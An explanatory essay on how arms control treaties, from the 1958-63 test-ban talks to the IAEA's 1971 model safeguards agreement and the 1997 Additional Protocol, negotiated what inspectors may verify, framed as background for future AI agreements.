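# How arms control treaties settled what inspectors may verify, and what that implies for AI agreements

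## What do arms inspectors check, and why must the list be negotiated?

Verification lets governments find out whether the other parties to an arms control agreement are keeping it. In most modern treaties, it starts with each state making a declaration, a formal report of the items, places and activities that the treaty requires it to disclose. Inspectors visit some of the declared places and compare the report with what they find. They write up the result, and a political body of governments decides whether a mismatch is a clerical error, a reason to ask more questions or a breach.

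A government declares how much uranium is held at a factory that makes fuel for nuclear reactors. Inspectors go through the accounts, weigh some of the containers and check the seals they left last time. If the books show 500 kilograms and the scales show 480, they ask for an explanation, and often there is an innocent one. If there isn't, they can report that 20 kilograms are missing. They have no special insight into what the government meant to do with the material, and no authority to decide how other governments should respond.

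Inspectors who compare a declaration with a declared plant are checking only that plant, and they can miss an undeclared one nearby. Verification therefore depends heavily on the treaty's disclosure list, which sets out what states must declare, and on its scope, which covers everything inspectors may ask about, visit, measure or record. Governments negotiate both in detail because each addition lets foreigners see more.

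### Who inspects whom

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promise not to acquire any, and each signs an agreement that lets the agency inspect its nuclear material. The inspectors are agency employees from many countries, and they report their findings through the Director General to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. The Board can declare a state in non-compliance and refer it to the United Nations Security Council.

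For chemical weapons, the equivalent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which bans these weapons for every member. Its inspectors have watched states destroy their declared stockpiles, and they visit ordinary chemical plants whose products could be used in weapons. The inspectors belong to the OPCW's permanent staff, the secretariat, which reports to an Executive Council of 41 member states. A conference of all member states oversees the council.

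Under New START, the 2010 treaty that capped their long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia sent officers to inspect each other's bases and regularly exchanged data on their forces, according to NTI, a nuclear policy organisation. With no agency between them, each government received its own inspectors' findings and drew its own conclusions, and a joint commission handled disputes. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Russia stopped sending data in 2023 and the United States then did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

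### Why more access can make a deal harder

An officer who walks through a missile base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns the layout of the base and how alert the guards are. A chemist who takes samples to rule out nerve agent may leave with a company's recipe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman build a general theory on this problem. They ask why two rivals who would end up roughly level after an expensive arms race don't agree to stay level and save the money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, so Coe and Vaynman also ask why states refuse inspections.

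Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. The watching state can respond to arming by building weapons of its own or by going to war, and any such response is costly. A deal spares both sides these costs and so creates a surplus, part of which rewards the first state for holding back. That state will keep its word if cheating costs it at least as much as it expects to gain:

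δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches a secret arms effort in a given period, and λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period. S is the surplus from the deal, W is the value of conflict to the state once it is armed, and V is what the state gets if the deal collapses. The effort costs k, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state would lose if exposed, weighted by the chance of exposure. That chance includes success, because in the model everyone learns of a new weapon at once. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

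The inequality sets a minimum for τ, so monitoring must be good enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. The minimum is higher when a state could arm quickly or when the new weapon would greatly change the balance of power. Sometimes satellites and spies provide enough monitoring on their own, and the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. Warships are the classic example because they are large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else. Dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses, are much harder to monitor from outside.

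If satellites and spies can't reveal enough to deter cheating, the state has to admit inspectors. Inspectors raise τ, but what they see also improves the other side's prospects in a war or an arms race. Above some ceiling on openness, the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the floor is at or below this ceiling. Coe and Vaynman therefore predict no agreement when outside monitoring is too weak to deter cheating and any inspections strong enough to deter it would expose too much.

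In the model, states would always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Distrust alone therefore doesn't block arms control. This result assumes that enough access could make detection practically certain, and that inspection costs little compared with weapons or war.

Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from cases where officials left a record of what worried them. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq in the 1990s, the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his government obstructed visits to that office and to the palaces even after it had shelved the programmes. The CIA had in fact placed people in earlier inspection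 teams.

The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s are perhaps the most informative case, because the outcome changed while the weapons and the rivals stayed the same. Talks stalled while the United States was proposing inspections "anytime, anywhere", which its own officials came to see as too dangerous for American secrets. The talks succeeded in 1987, after American negotiators had narrowed the demand to a single production site and devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. But the Soviet leadership had meanwhile also decided that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The severity of the conflict therefore depends partly on what leaders believe, which makes the theory easier to apply to a past negotiation than to a future one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*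 raises a different objection, that rivals must first want a bargain and no inspection scheme can make them want one.

Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral agency could in principle solve this problem, since its inspectors could report on compliance and keep quiet about everything else. In practice, both sides have to trust the agency to report cheating and to keep spies out of its teams, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that it would keep spies out.

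### Three inspections or seven

The talks on banning nuclear tests, which ran from 1958 to 1963, show the conflict in a dispute over one number. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all said they wanted to end testing, partly because fallout from explosions in the air had alarmed the public. Tests in the air and under water were fairly easy to detect from a distance, but a deep underground test released no debris, and the only sign of it far away was a tremor.

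Seismologists of the time could often detect a tremor without being able to tell what had caused it. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical side of a comprehensive test ban, describes the one accepted test for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should first move it down at some stations. When the signal is weak, background noise hides that first movement. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva recommended a worldwide network of some 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90 percent of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 such cases a year, and the Americans estimated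 100.

In January 1959 American negotiators announced that new test data had raised the limit of reliable identification from five kilotons to about twenty. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton blasts. The physicist Albert Latter added that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity might produce a signal 300 times weaker, though a government panel thought a signal ten times weaker was more likely. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the true number of indistinguishable earthquakes had turned out to be roughly zero. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace Romney's error to inflated counts of small Soviet earthquakes and note that secrecy delayed its correction for years.

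The United States first wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically. Soviet negotiators replied that the number of inspections was a political matter. In February 1960 the United States accepted a quota and proposed about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. Richards and Zavales describe this as 30 percent of the unidentified events; Burr and Montford put it at 20 percent. The Soviet Union offered three that August and withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. In December 1962 Khrushchev returned to two or three, believing that an American ambassador had hinted at two to four. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number the ambassador had mentioned was eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

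Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, a commentary that applies the episode to AI, calls each figure a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The documents support this, and neither figure came from a seismologist's calculation. Khrushchev told Kennedy that he thought inspection unnecessary and was offering a quota only to get an agreement. Wiesner's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* records that American officials had considered falling back to five or six. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of a sceptical Senate. Meanwhile, the scientific case for the Soviet offer had grown stronger. By August 1962 American researchers expected only 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75, the cut-off in the 1960 proposal. Three visits would have covered 20 to 30 percent of those, about the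 share that Washington had once thought enough to deter cheating. This comparison makes the Soviet offer look somewhat better than it was, because by then the Americans wanted to ban smaller tests too.

Khrushchev seems to have resisted four extra visits because of what inspectors might learn about his missiles. In a July 1962 telegram, printed in a State Department *Editorial Note*, the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but that he probably cared more about concealing his relative weakness. Khrushchev later wrote much the same in his memoirs. The Admiralty had likewise wanted to hide how little it had. Khrushchev's suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

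Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, looked for a way to provide assurance while exposing few Soviet secrets. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with little of military value. Wiesner suggested accepting Khrushchev's three visits for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone, which he thought would deter cheating about as well as five visits anywhere. The proposal came too late, because on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three visits he had offered. Harriman, the chief American negotiator, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the Americans to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat. Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

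So the negotiators dropped underground tests, the only kind for which the West insisted on inspectors. The treaty they signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left each side to check with national technical means, its own satellites and remote sensors. Coe and Vaynman would expect this outcome, though secrecy was not the only obstacle to a comprehensive ban. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have approved one even with an agreed number of inspections, and the American military chiefs made a large underground testing programme a condition of their support for the limited treaty. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

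### The four decisions behind the number

The dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven was easy to follow, but it was not the only one. In April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the parties still had to settle how inspection would work (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and leave the rest for later, but Kennedy and Macmillan thought the number meant little until the rest was clear. In any inspection treaty, the parties also have to settle what is on the list, what inspectors may do on site, who can trigger an unplanned visit, and who can change the rules.

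For the test ban, negotiators had to define which tremors counted as suspicious. The Soviet Union wanted to exclude any event deeper than 60 kilometres, while the Americans wanted to include anything that nobody could positively identify as an earthquake. The inspectors' conduct on site also raised the problem of espionage. Kennedy was willing to accept any reasonable security measures on their journey to the site, as long as they could confirm where they were and search a limited area freely. Later treaties developed this kind of compromise into managed access, which lets the host hide unrelated secrets while inspectors still find out what they need to know.

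Negotiators argued separately over who could decide to send a team. This mattered because even a large quota of inspections is of little use to a state that cannot decide when to use it. Soviet negotiators at first demanded a veto over each visit. In 1962 the neutral states proposed letting an international commission choose which events to inspect, but the Western powers refused because they wanted to choose themselves.

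Authority to revise the rules attracted less attention, but an American explosion showed how much it could matter. In 1960 the Soviet Union had proposed limiting each inspection to 200 square kilometres around the estimated source of the tremor. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton nuclear device, codenamed GNOME, in a New Mexico salt bed. Seismologists misjudged the location by enough that the real site lay outside such an area. The explosion took place at a depth of roughly 350 metres, but they estimated about 130 kilometres, and the Soviet depth rule would have classified an event at that estimated depth as an earthquake. If the parties had written those criteria into a treaty in 1960 and given nobody the power to amend them, inspectors would have had no right to visit the site of a real nuclear explosion.

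## How did the 1971 model agreement limit nuclear inspectors?

The test-ban negotiators gave up before anyone had to write working rules for inspectors, so that task fell to members of the IAEA seven years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in March 1970, required safeguards agreements but left most of their contents open. The IAEA's Board of Governors therefore set up a Safeguards Committee (Committee 22) to draft a model agreement. Any member state could attend, and 40 to 50 usually did. The work took 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971, according to the West German delegate, Werner Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, a set of recollections by five of the negotiators.

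The 1971 model agreement, INFCIRC/153 (short for "information circular"), is the template for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which place all of a state's peaceful nuclear material under IAEA verification. According to the Belfer Center's *Future Directions in IAEA Safeguards* (2024), South Sudan is the only state without nuclear weapons that has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so all nuclear material outside the nine nuclear-armed states is legally subject to safeguards.

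### What governments wanted from the committee

The agency already inspected some plants, mostly because the country that supplied the fuel or equipment had made inspection a condition of sale. The older rules put no limit on where inspectors could go inside such a plant. Some governments would have accepted extending those rules to everyone, but those with large civil nuclear industries would not. The treaty exempted the recognised nuclear powers from compulsory inspection, so West German and Japanese firms would have to open their plants to inspectors while some of their competitors did not. Ungerer recalls a fear that this would hold back their economies and their technology. The United States and Britain responded by offering to put their own civil plants under safeguards, but the Soviet Union refused to do the same.

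*The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga 2001), a doctoral thesis that draws on the committee's records, shows that West Germany, the country Moscow most wanted inspected, had unusual leverage over how inspection would work. The Soviet Union wanted strict controls largely because it feared a West German bomb. It at first rejected the West German idea of confining inspectors to a few agreed points in each plant, but dropped its objection when the West Germans convinced it that they would not join the treaty otherwise. The United States also came round to the West German approach and promoted it over the IAEA's protests. When a former IAEA official complained, the Americans replied that the agency existed to serve its members.

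Japan's main worry was that members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, would get lighter treatment than Japan. Euratom had its own inspectors, and its members did not want to be inspected twice, but the Soviet Union dismissed Euratom's checks as self-inspection. Japan argued that each state should keep its own accounts and that the IAEA should only verify them. The American negotiator, Myron Kratzer, writing alongside Ungerer, accepted a large role for national accounts but held that inspectors must also take their own measurements, since a finding of no diversion could not rest on the inspected party's word.

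The Australian Government's *Brief for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) gave delegates eleven principles for the negotiations and told them to take care about presenting these as the government's position. Under these principles, inspectors would be kept out of mines and out of any plant that Australia had not itself designated. Australia could reject an inspector at any time without giving reasons. It could also withhold the design of a commercially sensitive plant, in which case inspectors would measure only what went in and what came out. Another principle exempted uranium enriched to less than "X percent" (enrichment is the share of the isotopes that sustain a chain reaction), with a note that experts would supply the number.

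In the Australian Government's *Briefing Background Paper* (1970), dated five days after the committee's first meeting, officials advised settling the Euratom question first, backing Japan's demand for uniform treatment and recruiting like-minded states. They also warned that the existing system, if applied to a growing industry, could become extremely expensive within twenty years and probably wouldn't work very well.

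Australia got much of what it asked for. The final text exempts mining and ore processing and lets states reject individual inspectors. The agency pays most of the cost from its regular budget. The committee did not adopt the general exemption for low-enriched uranium or the limit to designated plants.

### How the accounts work

The committee based the system on accounting for nuclear material. The model agreement, reproduced online by the Federation of American Scientists, sets the objective as the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of that material. The agency's guidelines define a significant quantity as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to David Fischer's 1997 official history of the IAEA. A state would need roughly that much for its first bomb.

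Full accounting starts when the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The United States and the agency's secretariat wanted it to start one step earlier, with the concentrate that ore plants produce, but Ozga records that South Africa flatly refused.

From then on, the material is always in some material balance area. This is a zone, often a plant or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can count what is inside. The operator records each receipt, shipment and measurement and keeps the records for at least five years. The state reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, and it reports again within 30 days of each physical count. Inspectors compare the reports with the records, and both with the material, using this sum:

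material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − physical count

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 400 and ships out 380. The books should show 120. If the count is 118, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. This doesn't necessarily mean theft, because some plutonium sticks to the equipment and every measurement has an error. But the error can also hide a theft. If the plant can measure its yearly intake only to within 2 percent, the uncertainty is 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. For this reason, the agency's technical conclusion is the amount unaccounted for in each area, with its limits of accuracy. Seals and cameras help by showing whether anyone has moved material between counts.

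This bookkeeping made the West German idea workable. An inspector who can measure what enters an area, what leaves it and what is in storage has little need to see the machinery in between. The model agreement calls the places where inspectors take these measurements "strategic points". Together, these points must provide all the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards under normal conditions.

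Of the negotiators, Kratzer wrote that the agency selects the points, and Ungerer wrote that the state and the agency define them jointly. Each was partly right, because the agency picks the points after studying the plant's design, but both parties must then agree to the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed document that specifies them. The state has a reason not to delay agreement, because until the document specifies the points, inspectors checking the state's first report may go to any location where the report indicates nuclear material.

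### What inspectors may ask for and whom a state may refuse

The agency may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study the drawings on the state's premises instead of taking them to Vienna. The agency may share what it learns only with the Board and with staff who need it for their work. The Director General had proposed a shorter clause on commercial secrets, and the committee strengthened it. Ozga notes that Hungary warned against this, arguing that too much emphasis on limiting verification would make it less effective.

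A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a single process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors then measure the material entering and leaving the step without looking inside it. Australia had wanted much the same protection for whole plants.

States can also reject individual inspectors. The Director General proposes a named official and gives that person's nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or decline. The state can later object to an inspector it has already accepted, and the agency must then propose someone else. The agreement does not require the state to give a reason. As a check on abuse, the Director General can take repeated refusals to the Board if they impede inspections.

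On a routine inspection, which follows standing rules and involves no accusation of cheating, inspectors have access only to the strategic points and the records. They must give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and at least a week's notice at most other plants. State officials may accompany inspectors but must not delay them. Inspectors may not operate any equipment, so they must ask to have a valve opened, for example. In unusual circumstances, a state may restrict access further if it promptly arranges another way for the agency to do its work.

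Several states wanted tighter limits than these. Japan tried to abolish unannounced visits, but the committee let the agency make some of its routine inspections without warning. Japan also wanted inspectors to rely on seals and instruments that the state had installed. It partly succeeded, since the agency can install its own devices only if the Subsidiary Arrangements provide for it. West Germany proposed that inspectors should go beyond the strategic points only after a state had reported an abnormal loss. The United States objected that such a loss might never appear in a state's report. The final text therefore also allows special inspections, which go beyond the routine effort or places, when the agency considers its information inadequate.

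### How much inspection a state must accept

Governments also wanted to know how many days inspectors would spend in their plants. Paragraph 80 of the model agreement sets yearly ceilings on inspection time in "man-days", called person-days here. A person-day is one inspector having access to a plant for up to eight hours, and 300 person-days make a person-year. The ceilings depend on the kind of plant and on E, which is the plant's stock or yearly throughput of nuclear material, whichever is greater.

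| Facility | Ceiling on routine inspection, in person-days a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is more |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E |

E is measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the mass in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram at 90 percent counts as 0.81 and a kilogram at 3 percent as 0.0009. Plants with no more than five effective kilograms get at most one routine inspection a year.

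If a plant makes reactor fuel from 400 kilograms of plutonium a year and never holds more than that, E is 400. The square root of 400 is 20, and 30 times 20 gives a limit of 600 person-days, enough for two inspectors to spend 300 days each at the plant. With 400 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, E would be 324 and the limit 540 person-days. The limit is never less than 450 person-days, or one and a half person-years, but this minimum matters only below 225 effective kilograms. For a plant with 100 kilograms of plutonium, the formula gives 300 person-days, so the limit is 450 instead.

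Because the ceiling rises with the square root of throughput, it allows fewer inspection days per kilogram at large plants. If throughput rises from 400 to 1,600 kilograms, the ceiling doubles to 1,200 person-days, but the amount that could disappear within a given percentage error quadruples. Kratzer pointed out, however, that the agency may pool the allowance for all of a state's plants in the same class and spend more days at the ones it is worried about. The state can ask for consultations if it thinks the agency is concentrating unduly on particular plants.

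These figures are maximums, and the agency has to keep actual inspection to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. It considers the quality of the state's own accounting, among other factors. The Japanese negotiator, Ryukichi Imai, wondered in his contribution to the collection with Ungerer whether the paragraphs on frequency might have been different with more time. He also wrote that delegates had not always shared an understanding of what they were agreeing to.

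### Does the agreement cover material that a state has hidden?

Imai's remark applies well to a later dispute over whether inspectors may check that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. A declaration is correct if the material listed on it is there, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The accounts, the strategic points and the inspection ceilings mostly serve to check correctness. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme outside its declared plants, and governments began to argue seriously over whether the 1971 text had already given the agency authority to check completeness.

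Laura Rockwood, who spent years as a senior lawyer at the IAEA, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) that the model agreement already allowed the agency to look beyond the material a state declared. She starts from paragraph 2, which gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities in the state, without limiting this to declared material. The drafters also rejected one member's proposal that inspection "shall be concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned". The IAEA's Board acted on the wider reading several times between 1991 and 1993. For example, it asked the Director General to verify the completeness of South Africa's inventory, and it took the same position on North Korea's first report.

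Other clauses also suggest that safeguards cover material a state hasn't declared. Material becomes subject to full safeguards when it reaches a certain purity, whether or not the state has reported it. The Board may act if the agency cannot verify that no material "required to be safeguarded" has been diverted, and that phrase naturally includes material a state should have declared but didn't.

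The international lawyer Dan Joyner argues for the narrow reading in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014). Paragraph 2 provides for safeguards "in accordance with the terms of" the agreement, and almost all of those terms concern declared material. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to read a clause in its context. Joyner thinks it would have made no sense for the drafters to give the agency a vast duty but the means to carry out only half of it. He gives little weight to the Board's later decisions, because each safeguards agreement is a treaty between the agency and one state, and one party's governing body cannot settle its meaning. He adds that the Additional Protocol, the 1997 model agreement that widened the information and access states give the IAEA, would have been pointless if inspectors already had the authority to search.

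Rockwood answers this last argument by distinguishing a duty from the means of carrying it out. The 1971 text gave the agency the duty but few tools, mainly special inspections, and the protocol added routine tools. Joyner calls the distinction illusory. But he accepts that special inspections can address undeclared material, and so concedes that the agreement covers such material at least to that extent. His description of these inspections as a cooperative procedure that needs the state's permission is incomplete, because the Board can call on a state to act without delay if it finds the matter essential and urgent. Fischer concludes that these provisions could in principle let inspectors reach any place in the country.

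It is still disputed whether the agency may look for signs of hidden material before it has grounds for a special inspection, and whether it may withhold a favourable conclusion about a state until its doubts are settled. On this point the negotiating record gives Rockwood less support. Ozga describes a proposal, apparently American, to let the agency check information from all sources about the quantity and location of a state's nuclear material, which the committee dismissed. Australia had objected that a hostile neighbour might feed the agency false reports and so trigger something close to a police investigation. Italy's governor could not conceive of the agency concerning itself with material that a state had not listed in its own inventory, and South Africa made a proposal in line with that view.

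Even the United States, which later argued for the wide reading, seems to have expected little searching. Its representatives told an IAEA official at the time that the agency need not look for clandestine plants, because Washington would pass on information when necessary. The safeguards expert Mason Willrich had written in 1968 that a search of all suspected sites would probably be so intrusive that many states would reject the treaty. Coe and Vaynman later included this limit on how much openness states will accept in their model.

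Joyner complains in another post, Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), that the history Rockwood relies on contains very little about the views of governments other than the American one. The statements Ozga collected partly fill this gap and suggest that several delegations held the narrow view, but those delegations failed to get it into the text. The rejection of the "solely" proposal is difficult to explain if everyone agreed that undeclared material was outside the agency's remit. Rockwood therefore seems to be right about what the agency must verify, and Joyner has the stronger argument about how far it could investigate without new authority.

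The agency's own staff came to a similar position. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, follow the debate through the Board's records. In 1995 the secretariat set out two ways of reading the existing agreements. Under the first, a duty to check for undeclared material implied whatever powers the duty required. Under the second, the agency might have the duty, but the agreements had to state each power explicitly. Spain leaned towards the first and Egypt preferred the second. The secretariat told the Board that it should not read more authority into the agreements than they clearly implied, particularly since the agency was only one of the two parties to each. States could allow extra measures voluntarily but could later change their minds, so the secretariat wanted a new legal instrument that each state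 would sign.

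## Who chose what states must declare under the Additional Protocol?

In 1995 the secretariat asked for the legal instrument that became the Additional Protocol. By then governments had been arguing for three years over what else states should have to declare, a dispute that started with what inspectors found in Iraq.

### What Iraq did not have to declare

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors far wider rights in Iraq than any safeguards agreement had. The agency had for years inspected two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Al Tuwaitha research centre. Inspectors now learned that Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium, enriched uranium and worked on a bomb component elsewhere on the same site, partly in buildings next to the inspected ones. Iraq also had larger plants at undeclared sites around the country.

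Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material. But Rosenthal and colleagues point out that it had no duty to report several other parts of its nuclear programme. A plant at Al Qaim had produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate, for which the 1971 agreement did not require full accounting. The factories that made magnets and centrifuge rotors for enriching uranium handled no nuclear material, so the agreement did not cover them. Foreign companies sold Iraq centrifuge parts and specialised power supplies, and their governments did not have to report the sales to the agency. Iraq could also build a complete nuclear plant without declaring it until 180 days before it brought in nuclear material.

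The Board of Governors dealt with the 180-day rule in February 1992, when it called on states to submit designs as soon as they decided to build. Closing the other gaps would require states to report things that had never been part of safeguards, and governments first had to agree on which ones to list.

### Who wrote the drafts

Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, told a US Senate committee in 1991 that the inspection system needed "sharper teeth". In 1993 an advisory group of safeguards experts recommended a range of new measures, and the secretariat set up Programme 93+2 to turn them into proposals within two years. The programme's small staff built a "physical model", a map of the known routes from uranium ore to a finished weapon. The secretariat later used this model to choose which equipment and materials it wanted states to report.

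The IAEA secretariat dropped some of its most ambitious ideas before formal negotiations began. In 1994 its staff proposed using information about exports of dual-use equipment. The United States supported this and assumed that states would also report advanced laser research, high-explosives testing and work on advanced materials. That November the staff suggested that states should report on industrial, commercial and military installations close to nuclear sites. Rosenthal and colleagues found no comment for or against this idea in the Board's records, yet by May 1995 the secretariat had removed it, along with nuclear research at universities and the passages on dual-use equipment. Governments were also consulting the secretariat privately, so we cannot tell from the records who asked for the cuts.

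The secretariat also wanted states to name the domestic firms that made important nuclear equipment, and it wanted access to the places that states declared. Brazil objected that a single Brazilian installation bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, and that all of them would become liable to inspection even though most of their work might have nothing to do with nuclear energy. The secretariat answered that it did not expect to ask for access to such firms.

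The secretariat wrote three drafts of the protocol between November 1995 and May 1996. The United States wanted the Board to adopt the third draft (GOV/2863) at its June meeting, but most other governments wanted to go through the text themselves. After twelve hours of debate over two days, the Board set up its twenty-fourth committee, open to all member states, and told it to start from the secretariat's draft.

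Committee 24 met four times between July 1996 and April 1997, and 61 states attended each of the first three sessions, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). Delegates first read the draft article by article and then sent in written amendments, which the secretariat compiled for a second reading in October. The chairman summed up the discussion of each article and used these summaries to write a "rolling text", which gave alternative wordings in square brackets where delegates disagreed. He revised it twice, and the Board approved the result unchanged on 15 May 1997.

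This method favoured whoever wrote the draft, because an item already in it could stay if nobody objected, while a government that disliked a passage had to propose an amendment and win support for it. From October 1996 the chairman also decided which amendments had enough support to go into the next version. Rosenthal and colleagues reconstruct these choices from the committee's official records, which summarise the speeches but omit the many private talks on difficult points.

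Many governments complained about fairness, as they had in 1970. Of the 32 that spoke in the June debate, 28 asked whether the new duties would apply to all states, including those with nuclear weapons. The United States eventually accepted every measure in the protocol, while China and Russia accepted only those that concerned their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the protocol would have won approval without these offers.

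### The manufacturing list

Annex I of the protocol covers the manufacture of items that a nuclear programme needs but that may contain no nuclear material. Iraq's rotor and magnet factories are the obvious models for this category. In its draft of May 1996, the secretariat listed sixteen kinds of item and asked states to report where anyone made, assembled or, in some cases, maintained them.

| Item in the secretariat's draft | Outcome in the committee |
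|---|---|
| Centrifuge rotor tubes and gas centrifuges | Kept |
| Diffusion membranes for enrichment | Kept |
| Laser systems for enrichment | Kept |
| Electromagnetic separators | Kept |
| Columns and extraction equipment for chemical enrichment | Kept |
| Nozzles and vortex tubes for aerodynamic enrichment | Kept |
| Uranium plasma generators | Kept |
| Zircaloy tubes | Kept, as zirconium tubes |
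| Beryllium | Removed |
| Boron-10 | Removed |
| Enriched lithium | Removed |
| Tritium | Removed |
| Heavy water and deuterium | Kept |
| Flasks for used reactor fuel | Kept |
| Control rods | Kept |
| Nuclear-grade graphite | Kept |

The committee also added machines for chopping up used fuel, proposed by Austria, and hot cells, proposed by the United States. Hot cells are shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. Adding special tanks that prevent an accidental chain reaction brought the final number to fifteen.

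Argentina, Egypt, Germany and Spain wanted to delete every mention of "maintenance". The secretariat resisted, because a state that had bought its equipment abroad would have no factory to report but would certainly need someone to maintain the machines. It added that workers who clean an electromagnetic separator recover enough enriched uranium to add significantly to the plant's output. The chairman nevertheless left maintenance out of the October text. The committee accepted this, reasoning that a state that maintained such equipment would almost always do at least some of the work at a place it had to report anyway.

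Governments also disagreed about machines built for other purposes. The United States wanted to cover equipment that separates light isotopes if someone could adapt it for uranium. Germany replied that no government could be expected to recognise every technology that might be adapted. Algeria wanted to count an electromagnetic separator only if it was already working and could produce significant quantities each year. That rule would have exempted a plant under construction, such as the one Iraq had been building at Ash Sharqat. Austria instead suggested covering separators with a beam current of at least 50 milliamps, and the chairman adopted that threshold.

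The longest argument was about the dual-use materials. Japan wanted to remove tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and enriched lithium from the list. Both are used in hydrogen bombs. Japan argued that no state could build a hydrogen bomb without first having an atomic bomb, so these materials would not be a concern if the stronger safeguards prevented the atomic bomb. In the October text, the chairman deleted lithium and limited the tritium entry to plants that recover it.

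In January 1997 Canada presented a complete new list, which contained no tritium, beryllium or boron-10. Canada said it had consulted various states informally and that they generally supported the result. All three materials had been in every earlier version, but delegations that wanted them now had to argue for putting them back.

Australia, Austria, Algeria and New Zealand tried to restore tritium. They pointed out that it also boosts the yield of ordinary fission weapons, which a reasonably competent country could manage in its first weapons programme. This contradicted Japan's assumption that tritium mattered only at a later stage, but Japan, Canada and France still insisted on leaving it out. Greece, Sweden, Austria and Finland defended beryllium as a sign of what a country's industry could make. Beryllium can also reflect neutrons back into a research reactor, helping to produce material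 of strategic importance. Algeria, Japan and the United States answered that other substances, even water, would do the same. The American position is surprising, since the United States had pushed for dual-use reporting in 1994.

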